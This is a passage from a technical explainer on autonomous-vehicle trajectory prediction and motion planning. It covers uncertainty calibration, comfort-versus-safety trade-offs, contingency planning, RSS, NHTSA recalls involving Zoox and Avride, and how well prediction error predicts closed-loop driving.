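Calibrating each kind of situation separately is one way to avoid a single average. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for a transformer predictor on nuPlan, another public driving dataset, in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*. They measured errors along and across the road and statistically modelled how errors at different moments are related. The table gives the share of paths covered over the whole 8 s horizon and the average area of a region.

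| Situation | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1%, 29 m² | 96.9%, 96 m² | 99.0%, 529 m² |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 84.8%, 41 m² | 92.8%, 118 m² | 96.5%, 390 m² |
| Lane changes | 82.7%, 69 m² | 88.3%, 233 m² | 93.7%, 657 m² |
| Intersections | 83.0%, 303 m² | 91.6%, 691 m² | 95.8%, 1,313 m² |

At the 90% target, the regions at intersections were seven times as large as those in normal driving, so a single size would not have suited both. Coverage in lane changes fell slightly short of the two higher targets. In normal driving it was well above all three, so those regions were larger than necessary.

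These figures make the method look better than it is, because a path counts as covered if it stays inside the region around any candidate, but the areas are averages for a single candidate at a single moment. Since the right candidate isn't known in advance, a planner may have to allow for several such regions at once.

Fixed categories also miss changes within a drive. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors fall into a low group and a high group, and that a car can move between them from moment to moment. The high group made up 5.9% to 42.3% of cases, depending on the predictor and dataset.

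Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the region while the car drives. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives its update rule as

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the current region, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, one miss lowers αₜ from 5% to 4.05%, which enlarges the next region. Each success raises it by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

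This rule keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even if traffic or weather changes. But it reacts only after a miss, and a six-second forecast takes six seconds to check. The misses could also cluster in the few moments when another car cuts in, while long stretches of empty road keep the average on target.

### The cost of wider regions

Higher coverage takes up road space that the planner could otherwise use. In the nuPlan results, raising the target from 90% to 95% increased coverage at intersections by 4.2 percentage points but nearly doubled the area. In normal driving, coverage rose by 2.1 points and the area grew more than fivefold.

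Predicted regions can be smaller if their shapes fit the possible paths more closely. A single box that contains both a left and a right turn also includes the empty space between them. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses a separate region for each candidate path and still covers about 90% of paths. In scenes with varied movement, the box's sides were typically two to three times as long as those of the separate regions. However, a rival method produced smaller regions in one of the five pedestrian scenes.

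A planner could instead rely only on the early part of a forecast, where the regions are small. Shu and colleagues set a limit on uncertainty and calculated when each forecast would exceed it. With the 80% target, forecasts stayed within the limit for 3.9 s in normal driving but only 1.1 s at intersections. The car waiting in the side street needs several seconds to pull out and get up to speed, so 1.1 s is too short. If the planner used the full forecast with 90% coverage, it would have to avoid an average of 691 m² per candidate, the area of a 3.5 m lane almost 200 m long, and might never find a gap.

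## Choosing a safe and comfortable manoeuvre when the forecast is uncertain

A planner cannot avoid every place another vehicle might go, so it has to accept some risk. It needs a way to weigh that risk against lost time and a rough ride.

### The planner's cost

Many planners generate a set of possible paths and speeds for the ego vehicle, calculate a cost for each and choose the cheapest. A simple cost over the next T seconds is

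$$J = \int_0^T \left[ w_v (v_0 - v)^2 + w_a a^2 + w_j j^2 \right] dt + w_c P_c.$$

The first term penalises driving below the desired speed v₀. The next two penalise acceleration a (including braking) and jerk j, and the last penalises the probability of a collision, P_c. The weights w set how much each term counts relative to the others. Suppose wₐ is 1 and w_c is a million. Braking at 4 m/s² for 2 s then adds 4² × 2 = 32 to the total penalty, so if the other terms stay the same, braking is worthwhile when it lowers the collision probability by more than 32 in a million.

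Passengers tolerate far less braking than a car can deliver. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) report in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* that earlier experiments put comfortable peak braking between 0.5 and 1.3 m/s². On average, people notice a change in jerk of about 0.5 m/s³. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) gives limits of 1 m/s³ for comfortable jerk and 2 m/s³ for acceptable jerk. These thresholds are approximate. The professional chauffeur whose driving Horn and colleagues recorded produced jerk of up to 1.5 m/s³ just by releasing the accelerator.

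A planner needs separate limits on sideways motion. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, sideways and rotational movement affected passengers' ratings more than braking and accelerating did, so a planner that swerves to avoid braking may give a worse ride.

The timing of the braking matters as well as its peak. Horn and colleagues drove 36 people around a German test track in an automated Volkswagen and compared three ways of slowing down. In one, the deceleration rose steadily to 1.0 m/s². The other two copied a chauffeur's braking, with a first step of 0.5 m/s² for 2 s and then a second step to 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². Participants found all three comfortable, and more of them preferred the gentler two-step version than either of the others. The track had no other traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how passengers feel about a gentle start to braking when the gap ahead is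 closing.

A planner can penalise discomfort but still allow it in an emergency, or it can set a limit on discomfort that applies even then. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) tested strict limits on software that learned to drive by trial and error in simulated scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The table gives the share of vehicles that reached their goal and the share that collided.

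| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Extremes of human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% |
| Comfort of seated passengers | 92.7% | 2.27% |

Without limits, the software avoided collisions by swerving and braking at the last second, with jerk of up to about 46 times the looser limit. A real car would not reproduce the results in the first row, so it is fairer to compare the second and third. Tightening the limit from one set for extreme driving to one set for comfortable driving raised collisions by more than a third. However, every vehicle in a scene ran the same restricted software, so the figures don't measure the risk for a single car driven gently among human drivers.

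Penalising discomfort, rather than strictly limiting it, lets a car brake hard to prevent a crash, which is worth the discomfort. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prefer a strict limit because software with a penalty will accept a rough manoeuvre whenever the benefit is large enough. A planner can penalise braking above about 1 m/s² and keep the strict limit for what the tyres can deliver.

### A car that may cut in

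Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car in the next lane is 20 m ahead and travelling at 12 m/s, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.2 that it will move into the ego vehicle's lane. The other driver's choice will be clear in one second. If the car cuts in, it will keep its speed, and the ego vehicle must stay at least 4 m behind it.

With Δv as the closing speed, s as the gap and s_min as the margin, the constant braking that just keeps the margin is

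$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(s - s_{\min})}.$$

Braking at once requires a deceleration of 8²/(2 × 16) = 2.0 m/s². If the ego vehicle holds its speed for the first second, the gap shrinks to 12 m and it must then brake at 8²/(2 × 8) = 4.0 m/s². If it eases off at 1 m/s² during that second, the closing speed falls to 7 m/s and the gap is 12.5 m, so it must then brake at 7²/(2 × 8.5) = 2.9 m/s².

| First second | Braking afterwards if the car cuts in | Speed lost if it doesn't | Expected braking cost |
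|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 4.0 m/s² | none | 6.4 |
| Ease off at 1 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1 m/s | 5.0 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2 m/s | 6.4 |

The last column shows the acceleration term of the cost, with wₐ = 1, averaged over the two futures. For holding speed, the term is zero four times in five and 4² × 2 s = 32 otherwise, which averages 6.4. Braking at once has the same average because its term is smaller than 32 but applies every time. Easing off has a lower average than either.

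The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. If the planner could never exceed a jerk of 2 m/s³, holding speed for a second would lead to a collision when the other car cut in, because matching its speed would use up about 15 m and the gap by then is only 12 m.

### Planning for the likeliest future or for the worst

The simplest planner takes the most probable future, plans the best path for it, and repeats this at every update. Here the most probable future has no cut-in, so the ego vehicle holds its speed. One time in five, it then has to brake at 4.0 m/s², about three times the top of the comfortable range. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) attributes late braking and unsafe manoeuvres to choosing a single future. This planner is fast, however, because it prepares only one plan.

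A worst-case planner calculates the cost of each plan under every future on its list and chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad:

$$\min_{u}\ \max_{k}\ J(u, k),$$

where u is a plan and k a future. In the example, it brakes at 2.0 m/s² at once. Four times in five, the braking turns out to be unnecessary.

The result also depends on which possible futures are included. If one of them is a car that cuts in and then brakes as hard as it can, 2.0 m/s² is nowhere near enough. But including every physically possible move would make it hard to drive beside another car. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that one rigorous worst-case method tends to produce defensive driving even in normal traffic. Exact calculation with this method also becomes impractical when the vehicle's state has about five or more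 variables.

### Limiting the probability of a collision

A third kind of planner minimises the cost under a limit ε on the probability of a collision, or of breaking the safety margin:

$$\min_{u}\ J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{collision} \mid u) \le \varepsilon.$$

For each candidate plan, the software adds up the probabilities of the futures in which the plan breaks the rule. It discards any plan whose total exceeds the limit and chooses the best-scoring plan from the rest.

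Suppose a plan may have at most a 1% chance of breaking the 4 m margin. On a dry road, all three plans in the example pass, because the car can brake at 4.0 m/s². On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it can brake at only 2.94 m/s². Holding speed would have a 20% chance of breaking the margin, so the planner discards that plan. Easing off needs 2.88 m/s² of braking, so it just passes.

The same limit can cover errors in the predicted position. If the gap has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the planner keeps

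$$\hat{s} - z\,\sigma \ge s_{\min},$$

where ŝ is the predicted gap and z is 2.33 for a limit of 1%. With σ = 1 m, the ego vehicle aims for 6.3 m instead of 4 m, which raises the immediate braking from 2.0 to 2.3 m/s².

A limit on collision probability is hard to set. A limit of one in 1,000 per manoeuvre would allow an average of one collision every ten hours for a car that made 100 such manoeuvres an hour. Many planners that use a probability limit also treat a scraped bumper and a head-on crash alike. A small change in a forecast can push a plan across the limit and abruptly change what the car does. The limit also relies on calibrated probabilities, so it fails if a predictor gives a cut-in a probability of 0.5% when the true figure is 20%.

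### Contingency plans

A contingency plan commits the ego vehicle only to its first moments and prepares a separate continuation for each possible future. Easing off in the example is a plan of this kind. The software builds it in four steps:

1. It lists the futures worth preparing for, here a cut-in and no cut-in.
2. It estimates the branching time, when the ego vehicle will be able to tell them apart.
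3. It searches for one shared opening and a continuation for each future, so that every branch stays safe and the average cost is as low as possible.
4. It carries out the first part of the opening, takes new sensor readings and starts again.

In the formulation by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, this amounts to

$$\min \sum_b w_b\, J(u^b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^b_t = u^{b'}_t \ \text{ for } t < t_b,$$

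with every branch b also subject to safety limits. The condition on the right makes all branches identical until the branching time t_b. It stops the planner from using information that it doesn't have yet. The weights w_b can be the predicted probabilities. A small weight makes a branch count less towards the average cost, but the branch still has to be safe.

The initial deceleration with the lowest expected braking penalty is about 0.3 m/s² at a probability of 0.05, almost exactly 1 m/s² at 0.2, and about 1.8 m/s² at 0.5. The ego vehicle's deceleration therefore increases smoothly with the probability, whereas a planner that follows only the most likely future does nothing until the probability passes one half.

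The branching time, when the other driver's choice becomes clear, matters even more than the probability of a cut-in. If the ego vehicle eases off at 1 m/s² for 1.5 s before then, it must brake at 4.1 m/s² afterwards. If it eases off for 2 s, it must brake at 9.0 m/s², which is more than a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 allows. If the branching time in the planning software is set too early, the vehicle will slow down too gently at first.

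Zheng, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with reactive planning, which switches to a fallback only after the software has detected the problem. A fallback can't help if the car is already in a state from which every action leads to a collision. In the example, the ego vehicle reaches such a state after holding its speed for 1.9 s. The gap is then 4.7 m, the shortest distance in which braking on that dry road can remove a speed difference of 8 m/s.

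Contingency planners usually plan only a few seconds ahead, so a branch can appear safe because it ends before the crash would happen. To prevent this, the software can require each branch to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, for example by stopping in its lane. It should also keep alternative branches until it is confident about what the other driver will do. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues give 95% as an example of the confidence needed. This only works if the forecasts are calibrated. An overconfident forecast, like Zoox's in April 2025, could cause the software to delete the branch that the car is about to need.

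### A contingency planner in simulated traffic

CoPlanner combines this idea with a generative predictor. It generates several possible versions of the next 4 s for the ego vehicle and its neighbours, keeps three of these openings, and extends each into three versions of the following 4 s. It then scores each ego path by its average result across the three futures that share its opening. If no opening is acceptable, the car makes an emergency stop.

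Zhong and colleagues tested CoPlanner on nuPlan in closed-loop simulations of 15 s each, in which the planner drove the car. The surrounding cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and reacted to the planner's car. The score, from 0 to 100, combines collisions, time to collision, staying on the road, comfort and progress.

| Planner | General test (1,118 scenes) | Hard test (272 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
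| Diffusion Planner, no refinement | 75.3 | 61.2 |
| CoPlanner, no refinement | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| CoPlanner, refined | 93.1 | 78.6 |

Refinement, an extra processing step that improves the planned path, raised CoPlanner's score by 14 points on both tests, far more than anything else in the comparison. With refinement, CoPlanner led the general test by only 0.2 points and trailed Diffusion Planner on the hard scenes, where preparing for several futures should help most. Zhong and colleagues attribute the result on the hard scenes to their scoring formula, which is known to be less informative there.

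The ablation isolates the effect of scoring across several futures. Both versions used refinement. The score was 92.95 when the planner scored only the first 4 s and 93.13 when it averaged over branching futures. Comfort rose from 92.7 to 94.3 and the time-to-collision score from 93.4 to 94.8, but the collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. In this test, contingency planning made the ride smoother, but there was little sign that it prevented crashes.

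CoPlanner's design may explain part of the weak result. Each opening fixes the first 4 s for every modelled vehicle, including the neighbours. A cut-in after one second would belong to a different opening, and the planner picks the opening with the best score instead of preparing for several. It also weights its three futures equally, whatever their probabilities. Zhong and colleagues list the missing probabilities and the fixed branching time as limitations.

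In the general test, a replay of the human driver's recorded path scored only 80.3, well below the refined planners. The human driver had responded to the real traffic, but the simulated cars moved differently, so a planner's score of 93 doesn't mean it drives better than a person.

### The general form of the problem

A contingency plan assumes that the uncertainty disappears at a known moment. The more general form is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner never sees the other drivers' intentions directly. It keeps a probability for every possible state of the scene, called its belief b. After each action a and observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

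$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The planner then looks for the rule for mapping beliefs to actions that has the lowest expected cost over time. Such a rule can select an action partly for the information it provides. For instance, edging towards a gap may show whether the driver behind will make room.

An exact solution takes an enormous amount of computation. With five possible actions and four distinguishable observations, each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20, so five steps give 3.2 million sequences and ten give about 10 trillion. Yang, Negash and Yang (2025), in *Recent Advances in Interactive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that computation also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles when a planner calculates each driver's best choice given everyone else's.

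Real planners therefore evaluate only a small sample of the sequences or simplify the problem. The contingency plan in the example keeps two sequences. This makes it fast to compute, but it leaves out the benefit of manoeuvres that test how another driver will respond.

### When the ego vehicle's move changes the forecast

The forecast for the slower car may itself depend on what the ego vehicle does. Easing off leaves a bigger gap, which could encourage the other driver to move over. If it raised the probability of a cut-in from 20% to more than about 27%, easing off would have a higher expected braking cost than holding speed. The planner needs a forecast for each of its own plans,

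$$P(Y \mid X, M, u),$$

instead of one forecast for all of them. The size of the effect varies from driver to driver, and style inference can help to estimate it.

Ignoring this effect can leave the ego vehicle stuck. In heavy traffic, the possible positions of other vehicles soon cover every way forward, and standing still looks like the only safe plan. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem, a name from Trautman and Krause's 2010 work. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can cause it.

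A simple traffic formula shows how quickly the waiting grows. If cars pass at random at a rate of q per second and a driver needs a gap of τ seconds, the average wait is

$$\frac{e^{q\tau} - q\tau - 1}{q}.$$

An ego vehicle that assumes nobody will slow down for it might need a 6 s gap. Its average wait is 32 s when a car passes every 2 s on average, and more than six and a half minutes when a car passes every second on average. If approaching drivers slow down slightly, so that a 4 s gap is enough, the average wait in the heavier traffic falls to about 50 s.

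But counting on that cooperation is risky. The other driver may not have seen the ego vehicle or may expect it to give way. Recordings can also make drivers look more cooperative than they are. Suppose half of all drivers would let someone in, and people merge only after they see a driver make room. Almost every recorded merge would then follow a driver yielding. A network trained on these recordings could learn that merging makes others yield nearly every time, although forcing a merge would succeed only half the time.

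Simulated traffic can hide the same mistake. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model brake for whatever is in front of them, so they always respond when the planner's car pushes in. Zhong and colleagues call for tests with stronger simulated driver models and on real roads.

One safer approach is for the ego vehicle to make a small move it can still reverse and watch how other drivers respond. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) tested a planner that chooses actions partly for what they reveal about other drivers. The tests used small model cars as traffic, with 12 trials each for the full planner and two versions without some of its parts. In every trial, one of the two traffic cars was "friendly", meaning that a person steadily increased its following distance if the ego car tried to merge in front of it. The full planner merged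 faster than the other two versions, and all three kept similar minimum distances from the other cars.

That result supports probing as a solution to the freezing problem, but the test was small and every trial included a driver who would yield. On a real road there may be no such driver, so the planner still needs a branch in which it abandons the merge while it has enough space to do so.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

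Some safety checks don't need to know what a driver intends. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. For one car following another, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

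Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_max. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If the gap is at least d_min and these assumptions hold, the rear car doesn't hit the front one.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40 m, a headway of 2.0 s. Drivers on Michigan highways kept an average headway of 1.42 s, so a car with these settings would leave long gaps that other drivers could fill. Raising b_min to 6 m/s² reduces the gap to 22 m. The minimum gap therefore depends heavily on the chosen parameter values, and the right values vary with road grip.

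The same settings require a gap of 56 m to the car that may cut in at 12 m/s, but the actual gap is 20 m. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the sideways distance is also too short, so the ego vehicle may hold its speed while the other car stays in its own lane. If that car then cuts in, its driver is responsible under the rules, but the ego vehicle must still brake.

The ego vehicle can crash even when it is not to blame. If the car cuts in and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 29 m ahead of where the ego vehicle was when the braking began. The ego vehicle needs 35 m to stop, even if it brakes equally hard after half a second. Easing off beforehand would have reduced the impact, but the distance rule doesn't require it. RSS works better as a final check on a plan than as a way of choosing one.

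The guarantee also fails if the tracker misjudges the gap or misses the front car altogether. It can fail too if the front car hits a stationary object and stops faster than any brakes would allow. The formula covers only the gap ahead of the ego vehicle. The driver behind is responsible for the other gap, even though the ego vehicle's braking can make it too short.

### Zoox's unnecessary hard braking

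Two crashes in April 2024, described in Zoox's chronology for recall 25E-019, show that braking is not always the safe choice. On 24 April in Las Vegas, a Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. On 28 April in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle. Both vehicles had safety drivers. The crashes injured the motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025).

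Zoox told regulators that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously" in one kind of situation and "incorrectly anticipated a collision" in the other (NHTSA, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). NHTSA examined Zoox's hard-braking data and concluded that the company's vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries.

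How hard a car can safely brake depends on who is behind it. Suppose a motorcycle follows 10 m behind a car, both are travelling at 12 m/s, and the rider reacts after 1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at 6 m/s², the rider needs 24 m to stop but has only 22 m. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the rider stops with 4 m to spare. A planner that counts only the risk ahead will choose the harder braking even when the gentler braking would be enough.

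The San Francisco crash also shows that slowing down, which usually helps with a hazard in front, brings a vehicle approaching from behind closer. The planner has to compare what would happen with and without braking, using a forecast of how the rider will respond.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists 258 affected systems. Zoox had updated them all by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall in March 2025, and reported no further cases after 28 April 2024. The company's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was minor. It filed voluntarily "in light of NHTSA's position" and for transparency.

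### Avride's lane changes

NHTSA saw the opposite problem in Avride's cars. On 6 May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed cars changing lanes into the path of nearby vehicles or directly into them. Other cars failed to slow down for slow-moving or stopped vehicles ahead, or hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) states that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

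NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride submitted on 19 August, covers 223 vehicles and refers to 21 reported incidents. The software could make a vehicle veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to another vehicle in the next lane or leaving it enough room. Some of these moves were abrupt steering adjustments in response to a developing conflict. A planner can cause a crash if it swerves away from one vehicle without checking properly for another.

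Avride attributed the defect to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", but did not name prediction as the cause. An overconfident forecast would fit that description, but so would a vehicle the sensors missed or a planning objective that put too little weight on the next lane.

Avride tightened its software's rules in updates released between January and March 2026. The updates restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes whenever the software identified a potential conflict. Such rules work whatever caused the bad plan, as long as the software detects the other vehicle, but the cars may now wait longer for a gap. Avride finished installing the updates on 27 April, before the investigation opened, and said that its incidents per mile had fallen steadily, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA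 opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

An operator sat behind the wheel in every crash that NHTSA reviewed. Avride acknowledged that the sideways manoeuvres could happen with too little warning for the operator to take over. In July 2026 it released a further update that warns the operator of a possible collision, but this still leaves only moments to act. The recall covers only the sideways manoeuvres, not the failures to slow for vehicles ahead that NHTSA also saw in the videos.

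## Whether lower prediction error leads to better driving

Researchers usually rank predictors by their error on recorded traffic. This is called an open-loop test, because the car never acts on the forecasts. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the forecasts to drive the car, and each move changes the predictor's next input. A predictor that does well in one kind of test can do badly in the other.

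### What an error score leaves out

Suppose one car is parked at the kerb and another is about to cut in front of the ego vehicle. Predictor A places the parked car 3.5 m too far along the kerb but predicts the cut-in exactly. Predictor B gets the parked car right but expects the other car to stay in its lane, 3.5 m to the side of where it ends up. Both predictors have an average final error of 1.75 m across the two cars.

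A's mistake does not change the plan, because the parked car is out of the way in either position. B's mistake leads the planner to hold its speed. In the cut-in example from the previous section, holding speed for a second raised the braking needed from 2.0 to 4.0 m/s².

Best-of-six scoring can hide B's mistake completely if one of the six paths shows the cut-in, however low its probability. Error scores also don't account for how long the forecast took. They usually cover one forecast per scene, so they don't penalise a predictor whose top-ranked path keeps switching between two manoeuvres. The drivers in a recording were responding to the car that made it, so the scores don't measure how they would respond to the ego vehicle.

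Wang's experiment with joint forecasts shows that few changes in a forecast affect how the car drives. In one setting, removing the link between the ego vehicle and traffic changed the plans' relative costs in 87.9% of cases and their ranking in 26.5%, but it changed the planner's choice in only 8.1%. Most of the differences affected plans that the planner would have rejected anyway.

### Error on recordings and error while driving

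Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors in a simulator with traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. They ran each predictor in 50 scenarios with each of two planners. RVO is simple and avoids collisions over a short time window, while DESPOT searches through many possible futures and allows for uncertainty. The driving score averaged safety (time spent within 1 m of another road user), speed and jerk.

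Tran and colleagues first measured each predictor's error on recordings from the same simulator. With RVO, this error had no significant relationship with the driving score, while with DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to produce better driving. The team then measured the error during the simulated drives and found that lower error was associated with better driving.

One study attributes 77.0% of the mismatch between prediction error on recorded data and driving performance with the RVO planner, and 70.3% with DESPOT, to a "dynamics gap". This gap arises because changing the predictor changes how the ego vehicle moves, and other road users respond, which creates situations that the recordings don't contain.

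These percentages are rough, because they describe changes in a correlation across only eight predictors and the factors overlap. Scoring the best of several paths instead of a single path removed 70% of the mismatch with RVO, so the two shares add up to well over 100%. Bad driving could also cause higher prediction error instead of resulting from it, because it may put the car in awkward situations where traffic is harder to predict.

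A second experiment gave DESPOT about 0.03, 0.33 or 1 s of computing time to plan each simulated step, which lasted 0.03 s. The table gives driving scores (higher is better) for five of the predictors.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | 0.03 s to plan | 0.33 s to plan | 1 s to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
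| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

When the DESPOT planner ran in real time, the constant-velocity predictor led to better driving than every neural network. When the planner had 1 s per step, the LSTM did slightly better. DESPOT needs many forecasts for each plan, so a slow predictor leaves it time to examine only a few possible futures. Slow prediction would matter much less for a planner that needs one forecast per update, so the result does not show that constant velocity is good enough for driving in general.

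### Smaller predictors that drive as well

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a similar test with stronger predictors. They chose 50 scenes of 15 s from nuPlan in which the ego vehicle and another road user were heading for the same point and would have reached it within 3 s of each other. The other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the ego vehicle.

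Bouzidi and colleagues tested each predictor with two planners, one that used only the most probable path for each road user and one that was a contingency planner. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision. The "Mini" predictors are smaller versions made for the test.

| Predictor | Parameters | minADE on recordings | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
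|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.53 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 4% |
| Autobot | 1.5 million | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 million | 1.20 m | 0.580 | 0.805 | 4% |
| Simple motion formulas | none | 2.23 to 3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 | 4% |
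| Perfect forecasts | none | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |

Wayformer had the lowest error of the real predictors but did not produce the best driving with either planner. With the contingency planner, the best real predictor was MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and took 37 ms per forecast instead of 60 ms.

MTR-Mini's lead over MTR is small, however. A difference of 0.032 per scene adds up to less than the full score for two scenes over the 50 tested, and collision rates of 8% and 2% mean four collisions and one. The test therefore shows only that MTR's extra size brought no visible benefit, not that smaller predictors lead to better driving. Large differences in error did affect the contingency planner, which scored clearly lower with the simple formulas than with any learned predictor.

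The choice of planner affected scores more than the choice of learned predictor. Switching to the contingency planner raised the learned predictors' scores by 0.12 to 0.23, while the best and worst learned predictors differed by only 0.06 with that planner. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner collided in 12% of scenes.

Unstable forecasts may explain why Autobot did so badly with the single-path planner. Its forecasts shifted about twice as much from one update to the next as MTR's did, which forced the planner to keep changing course. The contingency planner was less sensitive to these shifts. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast stability and driving performance, so the importance of stability probably depends on the planner.

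Lower prediction error did not reliably go with better driving in this test, even though the other road users could not respond to the ego vehicle. The dynamics gap therefore cannot fully explain the mismatch.

### How larger models can improve both scores

Later evidence on complete driving systems is less conclusive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven systems that plan from sensor data. Open-loop error here means the distance between the system's planned path and the recorded one. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 m, but scored only 37.7 out of 100 in simulated driving. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the highest driving score, 65.9.

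Across all seven systems, the rank correlation between prediction error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. Seven systems are too few to tell whether the two are related, because a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance 43% of the time if there were no link. The result therefore doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the two are uncorrelated.

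Waymo's scaling study seems to contradict these findings, since more training compute reduced both open-loop error and closed-loop failures. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that other studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, while theirs varied only the scale of one design.

Two choices in the Waymo study also made agreement between prediction error and driving scores more likely. Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive, which removed a difference that can change driving scores without changing error much. Their closed-loop score penalises large differences in progress from the human driver, so it partly measures resemblance to the recording, as an open-loop score does.

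An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each metre of prediction error lowers the driving score by 10 points, and other traits, such as delay and stability, can raise or lower it by up to 5 points. Scaling up one design reduces its error from 2 m to 1 m and leaves the other traits much the same, so its driving score rises by about 10 points. If two unrelated predictors have errors of 0.60 m and 0.64 m, the difference in error changes the score by only 0.4 points, so the other traits determine which one drives better.

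The errors of leading predictors often differ by only a few centimetres. Bouzidi and colleagues note that 8 cm separated the top 20 entries on a Waymo leaderboard. A drop in error from several metres to one is good evidence of a better predictor, but we can infer little from a lead of a few centimetres about how the car will drive.

### Scores that take the planner into account

One remedy is to give more weight to errors that affect the ego vehicle's plan. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) and *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) both describe such a method. It learns a planning cost from recordings of human driving, then calculates how strongly that cost depends on the forecast for each road user. In simplified form, the weighted error is

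$$E = \sum_i w_i\,e_i, \qquad w_i \propto \left|\frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat{y}_i}\right|,$$

where eᵢ is the error for road user i, ŷᵢ is the forecast and C is the planning cost. If the parked car gets a weight of 0.05 and the car cutting in gets 0.95, predictor A scores 0.18 m and predictor B scores 3.3 m. Because the cost comes from human driving, the score does not depend on any one company's planner.

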